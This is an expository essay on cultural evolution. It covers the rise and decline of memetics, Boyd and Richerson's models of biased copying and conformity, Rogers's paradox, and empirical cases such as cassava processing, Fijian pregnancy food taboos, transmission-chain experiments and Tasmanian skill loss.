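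In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White argues that both memeticists and their critics wrongly treat replication as essential. Some memeticists stretch the word to include inaccurate copying, while some critics assume that a Darwinian account of culture requires perfect copying. He agrees with Boyd and Richerson that selection can build adaptations without perfect copying. Henrich and Boyd are confident that selection is stronger in culture than in genes, which would help compensate for less accurate copying, but their model cannot establish that it is stronger.

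### Can ideas evolve if people improve them on purpose?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the comparison between ideas and genes in *How the Mind Works* (1997), arguing that complex ideas do not come from accumulated copying errors, because somebody has to think them out. Gabora and Aerts make a similar objection in *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (2005). They argue that people do not retrieve ideas whole from memory but rebuild them each time, in the light of their other beliefs and their situation, so the changes are far from random. Gabora and Aerts accept that people may pass on a goulash recipe by simple imitation, but a child can also pick up racial prejudice from its elders without copying any particular phrase or gesture. They conclude that culture evolves, but only in small part by Darwinian means.

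Yet a computer model that Gabora published in 1995 suggests that directed invention and selection can work together. Its simulated agents neither died nor had offspring, and all began motionless. In each round, an agent could modify an action it had learned or copy a neighbour's. Agents could also estimate how good an action was before trying it, and base new actions on trends that had worked before. Gabora could switch off either ability. Both made better actions evolve faster, as did imitation. The fittest actions took over because agents copied them, even though the agents had not invented them at random. A simulation like this cannot show how much each process contributes in real societies.

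John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology, gives a general reply in Evolving Thoughts' *Darwinian evolution for culture* (2009). Natural selection does not require mutations to be equally likely, and the way organisms develop makes some variants much more likely than others. Selection only requires that the variants that arise differ in fitness by enough to outweigh luck. Intentions would make selection unnecessary only if people found the right answer so reliably that no variants were left to select among. Engineers may believe that they are this good, Wilkins says, but they still have to test their designs, which draw on centuries of other people's trial and error.

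This shows that selection can act on deliberate inventions, but not that it accounts for most of their design. Suppose an engineer designs two good pumps and the market picks one. By the previous section's measure, the market has supplied one bit of information, whereas the drawings for either pump may contain many thousands. Some of those bits came from earlier rounds of selection among pumps, and others from the engineer's reasoning. The share from each source probably differs between a suspension bridge, whose behaviour engineers can calculate in advance, and a folk remedy that nobody understands.

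A more recent objection is that culture doesn't have the problem Darwin's theory solved. Genetic Literacy Project's *Can culture evolve through natural selection?* points out that the theory explained how change can accumulate when each generation loses whatever its parents acquired during their lives. In culture, acquired changes can be passed on. Once someone had invented a teapot handle, later teapots could have handles too. Selection isn't needed to preserve the handle, but there is still selection among handles if some shapes sell better and other potters copy them.

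Some of the disagreement is over what to call Darwinian. In *Darwinism Extended*, Buskes (2013) uses the term for any process in which the results of one round of sorting go into the next, so he counts culture as Darwinian even though its variation is guided and acquired traits are inherited. Gabora and Aerts reserve the term for selection among randomly generated variants. Both sides agree that people invent things on purpose and copy some inventions more than others.

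Fracchia and Lewontin object that such theories leave out power, and their objection applies under either definition. If a king converts and orders his subjects to do the same, his religion gains many believers. A memeticist can say that the religion had high cultural fitness, meaning that many people adopted it from existing believers, but this restates the result without explaining why the king converted or how he enforced the order.

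### Why memetics faded

Memetics did produce some testable explanations. Dawkins noticed that people usually sing "for the sake of auld lang syne", although Robert Burns wrote only "for auld lang syne". He suggested that the "s" and "k" of "sake" are easy to hear above other voices, so a child who does not know the words picks up the wrong version even when most of the room is singing the right one. The mistake can therefore spread without anyone preferring it. He also proposed an experiment in which a few people would sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the extra "s" caught on.

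But most memeticists did not go on to do experiments like this. Chvaja argues that they spent too much effort on what memes are. Some thought memes were information stored in the connections between neurons. Others, such as William Benzon, thought memes were physical things like pots, knives and songs, and that the ideas behind these things were their effects. Blackmore avoided the question by defining a meme as anything that people pass on by imitation. Chvaja thinks memeticists became preoccupied with the question because Dawkins started from genetics, which led his followers to assume that evolution requires discrete replicators and to look for them.

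The field had its own journal, the *Journal of Memetics*, which began in 1997 and published 41 original studies before closing in 2005 for lack of good submissions. In the last issue, one of its editors, Bruce Edmonds, published "The revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy". He thought the narrow approach to memetics, which relies on a close analogy with genes, had failed. He distinguished it from a broad approach, which studies culture with evolutionary models and can do without the word "meme". According to New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), his remarks still held ten years later.

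Meanwhile, the rival school of Boyd, Richerson and their students had made faster progress by leaving the nature of cultural units open. They modelled when learning from others is beneficial and whom to copy, and later researchers tested some of their predictions in the laboratory. Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it and work with it, so his history explains why memetics lost support but doesn't show that its central claim was false.

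The rival school also accepts part of that claim, agreeing that some traditions spread even though they harm the people who follow them. Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme*, offers the European witch persecutions as a case that favours memetics, since the trials kept spreading while killing an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. But a theory without replicators can also allow for this, if people copy a practice out of fear or because those in authority follow it. The schools disagree about how common such cases are, and Chvaja complains that memeticists made them central without enough evidence.

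The word "meme" has become something of a burden to researchers. Kate Distin, who published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005, largely avoided it in her next book on the subject because she thought it would put readers off. In 2019 Blackmore wondered on her website whether memetics was the same as conventional cultural evolution theory, and whether any testable prediction could distinguish them. If they were the same, she said, she might as well give up memetics. Most researchers now speak of cultural variants and ask what makes people copy one variant, or one person, more than another.

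## How copying with preferences selects among traditions

The models that outlasted memetics count people instead of memes. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman collected their models in a 1981 book, using methods that Nichols and colleagues say they borrowed from population genetics and epidemiology. Boyd and Richerson followed in 1985 with *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. The basic quantity in these models is *p*, the share of a population that follows some practice, and the models describe how *p* changes each time people can learn from one another. For practices that vary by degree, such as how long to boil a root, the models track amounts instead of shares.

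Suppose a share *p* of the people in a fishing village use barbed hooks, which lose fewer fish than the plain hooks everyone else uses. If each learner copied a villager at random, *p* would change only through random drift. *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025), an online tutorial, rebuilds the standard models of the other processes that can change *p*.

### Improving what one has copied

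The simplest possibility is guided variation, in which people copy a practice and then improve it by their own efforts. Suppose that in each round a fraction *m* of those who still use plain hooks work out for themselves that a barb would help. The change in *p* is then

Δ*p* = *m*(1 − *p*)

With *m* = 0.05, half the village has barbed hooks after 14 rounds and 99% after 90. The spread is fastest at the start, when nearly everyone has yet to make the discovery. As *Model 2* in the tutorial shows, it can begin when no one has barbed hooks, and population size hardly matters, because no one's discovery depends on anyone else's. Copying matters because it preserves the gains. If young fishers all started with plain hooks and learned alone, the village would never get further than people can in one lifetime.

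The same process works on quantities such as boiling time. If each cook copies her mother's boiling time and then moves it a tenth of the way towards the time that tastes best to her, the remaining gap halves about every seven generations.

Guided variation leads to useful traits if people's own trials show them what works. But people also change what they copy to suit their tastes and intuitions, as in the attraction Sperber described. *Model 2* cites studies finding that portraits with averted eyes gradually gave way to portraits that look at the viewer, and that societies around the world independently came to use bloodletting as a treatment. The same equation applies whether people are discovering a better hook or a cure that only seems plausible.

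### Preferring one variant to another

Most people never invent a hook, but they can compare two. Boyd and Richerson used the term direct bias, now often called content bias, for a preference for copying one variant because of what it is like. Suppose each fisher looks at one other fisher's hook in each round. A user of plain hooks, of whom the share is 1 − *p*, sees a barbed hook with probability *p* and then switches with probability *B*. Users of barbed hooks keep them. Multiplying the three numbers gives the increase:

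Δ*p* = *Bp*(1 − *p*)

This has the same form as the equation for a favoured allele, with *B* in place of the selection coefficient *s*. The barbed hook therefore also spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and a graph of *p* over time is S-shaped. If some users of barbed hooks also switch back when they see a plain one, *B* is the difference between the two switching probabilities.

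A variant takes about 9.2/*B* rounds to go from 1% to 99%. If *B* is 0.1 and each fisher looks at one other fisher's hook a month, the barbed hook takes 92 months, or under eight years. An allele with a 5% advantage takes 9.2/0.05, or about 184 generations, which is about 4,600 years at 25 years per generation.

These rates are only illustrations. The hook spreads 600 times as fast as the allele because the preference for it is twice as strong as the selection on the allele, and a generation contains 300 months. According to *Model 6*, content bias gives much the same S-shaped curve when children learn from their two parents. If the fishers learned about hooks only from their parents, once in a lifetime, the barbed hook would need 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Traditions can therefore spread faster than genes even when the preference behind them is no stronger than natural selection, provided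 that people have many opportunities to change their minds.

Many innovations have spread along S-shaped curves, including hybrid seed corn among farmers and postage stamps among European countries. Henrich (2001) argued that these curves are evidence of biased copying, because people who learn only from their own experience do not generally produce them. But Lewens objected, as Nichols and colleagues report, that Henrich defined learning from experience broadly enough to include interaction with other people, so his two kinds of learning overlap. People who ignore one another can also produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose the price of a radio falls steadily and each household buys one as soon as it can afford to. If a few households are rich, many are in the middle and a few are poor, sales start slowly, speed up and then tail off. *Model 3* therefore warns against inferring biased copying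 from the shape of the curve alone.

### Copying the successful and the admired

A beginner who can't judge a hook may still see who brings home the most fish. Suppose fishers with barbed hooks catch 11 fish for every 10 that the others catch, and learners choose whom to copy in proportion to their catch. The share of barbed hooks then follows the same formula as the share of waxy aphids, *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*) with *s* = 0.1, so a share of 50% rises to 52.4% in one round of copying. Some learners will copy a fisher with a plain hook who was just lucky, but good luck is equally likely with either hook, so its effect mostly averages out in a large village.

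Unlike content bias, copying the successful may lead the learner to copy whatever else the successful fisher does, such as wearing a red cap. *Model 4* simulates this with 10,000 people, 1% of whom start with a useful trait that gives a 10% advantage. Most of that 1% also have a second trait that makes no difference to success and is rare in everyone else. Learners copy both traits from the same person. By the end nearly everyone has both, and under the simulation's starting rules the useless trait rises from about 6% of the population to about 95%. It would not become more common if it were equally common among people with and without the useful trait.

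A red cap that lost its wearers a few fish could spread in the same way, as long as the barbed hook gained them more than the cap lost. Someone who then used the hook without the cap would catch even more. Copying the successful can thus spread useless habits along with useful ones, and separating them requires more selective copying. The simpler method may still be better for a beginner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richerson and Boyd's argument that it is much easier to see who has succeeded than why.

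Copying prestigious people is a less direct way to find good hooks than copying those who catch the most fish, because the learner watches the people whom others admire without checking what they catch. Suppose learners are three times as likely to copy an admired person as anyone else. If 20% of the people with barbed hooks are admired, but only 10% of those with plain hooks, then people with barbed hooks are on average 1.4 times as likely to be copied as someone who isn't admired, and people with plain hooks 1.2 times. The ratio of barbed to plain hooks therefore grows by about 17% in one round of copying. If admiration were unrelated to hook type, the ratio would not change, and if people with plain hooks were admired more often, barbed hooks would become rarer.

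The 17% advantage also fades unless barbed hooks keep bringing their users admiration, for instance because the village respects large catches. A young fisher who copies an admired man's hook does not acquire his reputation, so admired fishers soon make up a smaller share of those with barbed hooks. Prestige therefore helps to spread useful techniques to the extent that people grant it for results.

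Copying with preferences can also reinforce itself. Boyd and Richerson modelled learners who copy an admired person's standards as well as his habits. A young man who copies a footballer's tattoo may also come to admire tattoos, and so choose a more heavily tattooed man to copy next. Under certain conditions, both the tattoos and the taste for them become increasingly extreme, much as peahens' preferences may have exaggerated the peacock's tail. *Model 4* mentions yam-growing in Micronesia as a possible real example.

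### Copying the majority

Boyd and Richerson define a conformist as someone who is more likely to adopt the majority's practice than a person copying at random would be. If 70% of the village uses barbed hooks, someone who copies a random villager has a 70% chance of using one, and a conformist has a higher chance. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, which covers anyone who goes along with the crowd.

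Their model, which *Model 5* works through, has each learner look at three people. If all three use the same hook, the learner adopts it. If two of the three use barbed hooks, random copying would give a probability of 2/3, and conformity raises this to 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* runs from 0 for random copying to 1 for always following the majority. If only one of the three uses a barbed hook, the probability is 1/3 − *D*/3. A learner meets two barbed hooks and a plain one with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and one barbed hook and two plain ones with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The effect of conformity on *p* is the difference between these two probabilities times *D*/3, which comes to

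Δ*p* = *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. With *D* = 1, a share of 70% becomes 78.4%, and a share of 30% becomes 21.6%. A share of exactly one half does not change, but any imbalance grows. The equation has no term for the properties of the hooks themselves.

Even a weak tendency to conform is enough to determine which variant takes over. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses another formula, in which the odds of adopting a variant are its current odds raised to a power *f*, and random copying corresponds to *f* = 1. With *f* = 1.1, a practice that 60% of people follow reaches 99% in about 26 rounds. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* finds that when there are more than two variants and learners look at three people, whichever variant is most common at the start takes over, even if it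 lacks a majority. A variant that starts with 40% of the village would eliminate two others that have 30% each.

Conformity can stop a better variant from spreading. If *B* and *D* are both small, their effects roughly add:

Δ*p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)[*B* + *D*(2*p* − 1)]

When almost nobody has a barbed hook, the part in square brackets is close to *B* − *D*, so the hook spreads only if the preference for it is stronger than the tendency to conform. With *B* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.3, the barbed hook dies out unless it first reaches a third of the village by some other means. Above a third it takes over, and conformity speeds its spread once more than half the village has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman made a related argument about nineteenth-century Italy, where the average family shrank from about five children to two. They argued that this could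 not have happened if women had simply adopted the most common preference around them, so women must have been willing to adopt the new preference while it was still rare.

Conforming can nevertheless be sensible for the person who does it. Suppose a newcomer doesn't know which local berries are safe, and each resident has a 70% chance of being right. If she copies one resident, she is right 70% of the time. If she follows the majority of three residents whose answers are independent, she is right 78.4% of the time. But if each resident is right only 30% of the time, following the majority lowers her chances to 21.6%. Conformity amplifies what a population has already learned, including its mistakes, so it relies on other forces to make the right answer common first.

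### Rogers's paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a population that copies does not necessarily do better than one that does not copy, even if copying saves people the trouble and danger of finding things out. He imagined an animal, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Genes determine whether each snerdwump investigates the environment for itself, which takes effort and can be dangerous, or copies a random member of the previous generation.

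*Model 18*, from the same series as the tutorial, gives a version with simple numbers. Every individual has a fitness of 1, plus another 1 if it behaves correctly. Investigators find the correct behaviour half the time and lose 0.2 whether or not they find it, so their average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The environment has a 90% chance of staying the same from one generation to the next. When it changes, everything the previous generation knew becomes wrong.

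The first imitator does very well. It copies an investigator, who was right half the time, and the answer is still valid nine times out of ten, so its fitness is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Natural selection therefore makes imitators more common. But then imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may be many generations old. If a share *q* of the population imitates, an imitator's average fitness is

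1 + 0.45(1 − *q*)/(1 − 0.9*q*)

This falls from 1.45 when imitators are very rare to 1 when nobody investigates. It equals 1.3 when *q* is 83%, at which point selection no longer favours either kind. Average fitness is then 1.3 for everyone, the same as before imitation began. Yet only a third of the population behaves correctly on average, compared with half when everyone investigated. Imitators are wrong more often, but they avoid the fitness loss from investigating, which offsets their extra errors.

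Changing the numbers does not remove the paradox. If investigating lowers fitness by only 0.1, the share of imitators settles at 56%, and average fitness is 1.4 with or without them. An investigator's fitness does not depend on how many others imitate, so as long as both kinds remain, selection must bring the imitators' fitness to the same level. As with the pushy aphids, selection spreads a trait without making the population fitter. Imitation raises average fitness in this model only if the environment never changes, because then the imitators' information never goes out of date.

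Rogers calculated that for 90% of the population to imitate while the correlation between behaviour and environment stayed at 0.9, the environment could change only once in 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. He cautiously suggested that people should therefore copy most where knowledge lasts. Which animal is most worth hunting may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide, while hunting techniques go out of date slowly and are hard to work out alone.

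### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers took it as agreed that culture has helped people to live in places where their ape ancestors could not, so he concluded that his model must lack whatever makes culture useful. He listed four omissions. Successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to serve as examples, and learners do not prefer useful behaviour. They also do not improve what they copy, and they cannot decide to copy only when the available information is good. The first three missing features are forces in Boyd and Richerson's models.

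In *Critical social learning* (2007), Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed a solution that relies on the learner's judgement. A critical learner copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. With the numbers above, a population of critical learners behaves correctly 91% of the time. Only 18% investigate in an average generation, so investigating lowers average fitness by less than 0.04. Average fitness is about 1.87, compared with 1.3 for Rogers's population. They found that once this strategy is common, no other strategy in their model can displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying itself lowers fitness much more than investigating does.

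The benefit depends on learners being able to tell when what they copied is unsatisfactory, which *Model 18* lets them do without any loss of fitness. If they could not tell, and investigated on randomly chosen occasions instead, natural selection would lead to the same mixture of imitation and investigation that Rogers found, and average fitness would return to 1.3.

Improving after copying goes further, because people can end up with techniques that none of them could have found alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observed that social learning in other species mostly spreads behaviour that individuals could have learned for themselves. Young rats, for example, come to prefer foods that they smell on the fur of other rats. Suppose instead that a trapper working alone can devise three improvements to a trap in a lifetime, while one who copies a finished trap has time to add one more improvement.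 After ten generations, the copied trap has twelve improvements, compared with three for a trap devised alone. Here too, trappers must be able to recognise an improvement, or their changes would be as likely to ruin the trap as to improve it.

### Telling better from worse

Liane Gabora, whose earlier simulation combined invention with imitation, thinks models of this kind leave out the most important part. In *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation* (2013), she objects that they describe how variants spread, but not how they arise or how one invention creates a use for another, as cars did for seat belts. The objection is partly fair, since *Bp*(1 − *p*) is zero until somebody has made a barbed hook. In a later version of her simulation, agents that could chain simple actions into longer ones kept finding better actions, while agents that could not settled on a fixed set. But these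 agents, like the earlier ones, could learn which kinds of action tended to be good. Her account gives invention a larger role than Boyd and Richerson's does, but it still needs agents that can distinguish good inventions from bad.

Copying therefore optimises only if something makes better variants more likely to be copied than worse ones. A fisher may compare two hooks and choose the better one. Beginners may copy whoever catches the most fish, even if no one understands why barbs work. People who eat the wrong mushroom may die before they can teach anyone. Quick, visible effects are the easiest to judge. A potter's customers can see at once that a lead glaze is shiny, but they may never connect it with an illness that develops over many years, so they prefer the shiny glaze.

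A better hook can spread even if fishers judge hooks poorly. Suppose fishers who see a different hook switch 11% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it is worse. No fisher would notice this difference in his own behaviour, but it makes *B* equal to 0.01. With one encounter a month, the better hook would still go from 1% of the village to 99% in about 77 years. If the percentages were reversed, the worse hook would take over just as quickly.

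## Evidence that traditions improve without a designer, and how fast

Cassava, a starchy root also called manioc, is a hard case for the idea that people improve traditions by preferring what works, because the harm from preparing it badly can take years to appear. Many varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the north-western Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the starch, fibre and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Joseph Henrich uses cassava to introduce "causal opacity", the difficulty of working out what each step of a practice does, in a chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*

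Henrich imagines a mother who boils her cassava, which removes the bitterness and most of the poison, and skips the later steps to save hours of work. Years later the remaining cyanide makes her family ill, and she has no reason to suspect the cassava. He concludes that people keep the later steps because everyone around them does, and that learners who trusted their own judgement would abandon them.

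Taste may be a simpler explanation. In the post *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and a co-author (2019) ask whether fully processed cassava just tastes better. If it does, cooks could have kept the extra days of processing for the flavour, and the safety would be a lucky side effect. Taste tests could help decide between the two explanations.

The health benefit is also less certain than the chemistry suggests. In a comment on LessWrong, DirectedEvolution quotes a report that Tukanoans have none of the disorders that researchers link to cassava in Africa, but adds that they might have evolved to clear cyanide better. Tukanoans also have safer alternatives to their toxic crop. According to Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, most indigenous growers in Amazonia prefer the more toxic varieties despite the extra work.

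Maize preparation is better evidence that a step in a tradition can matter without anyone knowing why. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) describes how Native American cooks add lye, ash or lime to maize, which frees the vitamin niacin. Europeans adopted the crop without this step. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book on culture reports that about three million Americans developed niacin deficiency as a result and up to 100,000 died. The step was therefore worth keeping, but this doesn't explain how it first spread. Cooks may have adopted it because lime also loosens the hulls and makes a better dough, which any cook would notice.

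### Food taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich studied another tradition, food taboos during pregnancy, in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. A common danger there is ciguatera, a poison made by microscopic algae. It builds up in large predatory fish, and it can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 adults, 58% remembered at least one episode of fish poisoning. More than 87% of the women said that custom forbade pregnant women to eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Fewer than 5% reported a taboo on staples such as yams.

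The researchers then asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies. The women's average rate of fish poisoning was 7.0% a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the number of poisonings is small. The pregnancies totalled about 200 years, so a rate of 4.3% means roughly nine poisonings, compared with fourteen at the ordinary rate.

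Almost every woman followed the taboos, so there was no comparison group, and Henrich and Henrich accept that they cannot tell from the figures whether the taboos were responsible. Pregnant women may avoid bad fish for other reasons. For example, many find the smell of all fish disgusting in the first three months, although the rate was still only 4.8% in the last 28 weeks.

When the researchers asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos, most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a quarter named "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth, and fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience. These answers fit the models in which people learn from their families and then from prestigious people. But they describe how women learn the taboos now that nearly everyone agrees about them, and the villagers may have arrived at the right list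 of fish in some other way.

The list also has errors. A minority of women avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. Villagers consider them similar to moray eels, so some women had probably extended the moray taboo to them. Other places have taboos that seem to do more harm than good. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that in Komodo, in eastern Indonesia, taboos handed from mother to daughter keep nutritious fish from infants and breastfeeding women. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* found no established link between the foods forbidden in South Africa's Eastern Cape and the harms women feared from them.

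Researchers can often think of a benefit once they know what people avoid. Pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia avoid carnivorous fish, and *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* points out that these fish accumulate more toxins. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* (2025) finds that farming women most often avoided starchy staples, and proposes a connection with difficult births. A fairer test would list all of a region's taboos before anyone checked which foods were dangerous. The Fijian case shows that a tradition can closely match a hidden danger, but we won't know how often traditions do until someone runs this test in many places.

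### Chains of learners

In a laboratory, researchers can follow a tradition from its start and test what people understand. In one experiment, students in Lille, France, formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. All but the first student in each chain saw the previous student's last two designs and how well each had done. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. Yet on a ten-question test of which wheels would roll faster, the average score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

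In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass lies, but most of the relevant theories mentioned only one of these factors. Students who inherited such a theory experimented less with the other factor and understood it less well than students who had inherited no theory.

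The experiment is weaker evidence for blind improvement than it may seem. The students saw a score for every design, which cooks preparing cassava don't get. They also had some useful intuitions, since they favoured weight positions that give a wheel a quick start. When François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021, understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. People may be able to improve a device without understanding it better than their predecessors did, but these results don't show that they could do so with no understanding at all.

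In 2022, Bill Thompson and colleagues tested whether choosing whom to copy can preserve a skill that is hard to pass on. Their 3,450 participants had to sort a hidden sequence of numbers, and passed their methods on through 12 generations in 20 populations. A few participants discovered efficient sorting algorithms. These complex methods persisted when learners could choose their teachers, but often died out when they could not, leaving people with worse methods that were easier to learn.

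The Price equation shows why choice makes this difference. Suppose a quarter of those who try to learn a complex method end up with a simple one. If learners pick teachers at random, the share using the complex method falls by a quarter each generation, and after 12 generations 3% of the original share remains. If people who use the complex method are 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as teachers, the method gains more learners than it loses while it is rare, and its share settles at 25%. Copying is equally inaccurate in both cases, but in the second case the selection term offsets the losses from copying errors.

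Languages can improve even when learners don't choose whom to learn from. In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith asked people to learn made-up words for 27 pictures, which differed in shape, colour and motion. Each person saw the words for about half the pictures and then named all of them, and the next person learned from those answers. After ten people the languages were much easier to learn, but mostly because one word had come to cover many different pictures. In a second experiment, the researchers removed such duplicates before passing a language on. The words then developed meaningful parts. In one chain of learners, the beginning of a word gave the colour and the end gave the motion, so a learner could name a picture she had never seen.

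No participant was trying to design a grammar. Each chain had one learner per generation, so in the first experiment no version spread by attracting more learners, and all of the change came from how people learned and remembered the words. This is attraction in Sperber's sense. It optimised ease of learning, and in the first experiment, where nobody removed duplicate words, the languages became less precise as a result.

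In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) object that research on copying has distracted attention from the other abilities that traditions need. People must also invent new techniques, be willing to give up what they already do, and tolerate years of practice with little reward. In the New Guinean village of Langda, apprentices start learning to make adzes at 12 or 13, and reaching the highest level of skill may take ten years or more. Singh and colleagues suggest that people accept this partly because they can imagine the distant benefits. The objection also applies to the wheel experiment, since perfect imitators who never tried a new arrangement of the weights would have passed on the first student's wheel unchanged.

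### Losing skills

Traditions can also get worse. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders. Bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and people stopped eating fish around the same time. In 2004 Henrich argued that the population, which he put at around 4,000, was too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

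In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount *α*, but they vary, and a few lucky or talented learners surpass their teacher. The spread of the copies is *β*. In a population of *N* people, the average skill changes in each generation by

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the typical loss in copying. The second grows with the population because the next generation copies the best learner, and the best of many is likely to be better than the best of a few. The 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution Henrich assumed for the copies. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). This threshold is about 1,700 people if *α* is eight times *β*, and about 4,600 if it is nine times *β*. A population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second,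 although the second is only slightly harder to copy.

The model assumes that everyone can find and watch the most skilled person on the island. If people learned only from their parents or within their own band, the total population would matter much less. Krist Vaesen and colleagues made this objection in 2016, and added that studies of hunter-gatherers had not found the expected relationship between population size and tool complexity. Local environmental risks often predicted tool complexity better. However, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, though they sampled only ten societies.

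The Tasmanian evidence can also be interpreted in other ways. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the simpler tools were adequate for the way Tasmanians lived. If so, people could have dropped the others because they no longer needed them. Beth Gott argued in 2002 that the historical records do not establish that Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire, a claim Slate Star Codex repeats. The Tasmanian record does not establish that people there lost useful skills because their population was small, although the model shows how that could happen.

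### Other animals

Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trained bumblebee pulled a string to get food. The technique spread to most of the foragers in its colony, although almost no bee could work it out alone. Bees do not seem to need any special ability to learn from each other this way. They learn to associate other bees with food, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a sound with food. When experimenters paired other bees with a bitter substance instead, the bees being trained began to avoid whatever the others visited.

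In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that opened only after two steps, the first of which brought no reward. No bee solved it alone. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward. In the same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box that none of them operated successfully in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, 14 others learned to use it.

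These experiments are strong evidence against some researchers' earlier view that only humans could copy what they could not invent. They do not show a tradition improving, because humans supplied the finished technique. They also do not show that such techniques arise in the wild, where a bee would get no reward for the first step, which is useless on its own.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, with no obvious limit on the kinds of thing people can learn and pass on. They argued that accumulation does not set it apart, because some animal traditions accumulate changes too. Borg and colleagues had taken a similar view, defining an open-ended system as one that can keep producing new traits with no limit fixed in advance. They also distinguished "tall" traditions, in which each change builds on earlier ones, from "wide"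 repertoires of many separate traditions. An animal species could have either without its culture being open-ended. In 2025, for example, Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues used field observations to simulate how young orangutans learn what to eat, and found that they would not acquire the full adult diet of around 250 foods without others to learn from. This is a wide repertoire, but its size is limited by the foods available in the forest.

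Open-endedness matters for optimisation because it offers a way off a local peak. No small change turns a spear into a bow, but someone who knows about springy wood and cord from other uses can combine them to make one. Borg and colleagues think human culture became unbounded during our evolution. This is hard to test directly, because any record of inventions is finite and a system with a very distant limit would leave a similar record. Still, no other species has produced anything like the range of human techniques.

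### How fast traditions change

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefact traits, such as arrowhead length and pot thickness, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Both were measured in darwins. A rate in darwins is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later average size to the earlier one, divided by the time in millions of years. If the average arrowhead grew from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century, the rate would be 0.095/0.0001, or about 950 darwins.

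The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these are misleading because rates depend on the time between measurements. If arrowheads grow by 10% in fifty years and shrink back to their original size in the next fifty, the rate is high over the first fifty years and zero over the whole century. Perreault therefore estimated typical rates for artefacts and animals over the same interval.

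| Time between measurements | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals |
|---|---|---|
| One month | about 1% | about 1% |
| One year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Over a thousand years, the artefacts changed nearly six times as fast as the animals, measured in darwins. Perreault also found that artefacts changed faster per generation, counting 20 years as a human generation. He may have underestimated cultural change over short periods, because he included only places where the same population seemed to have stayed. Where artefacts changed abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the old inhabitants had new ideas or new people had moved in.

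These figures measure change, which need not be improvement. Perreault ignored the direction of change, so a pot that became thinner counts the same as one that became thicker, and a shift in fashion counts the same as a better design. The sample includes clay pipes and window glass as well as weapons, and no one measured whether the later arrowheads were better for hunting.

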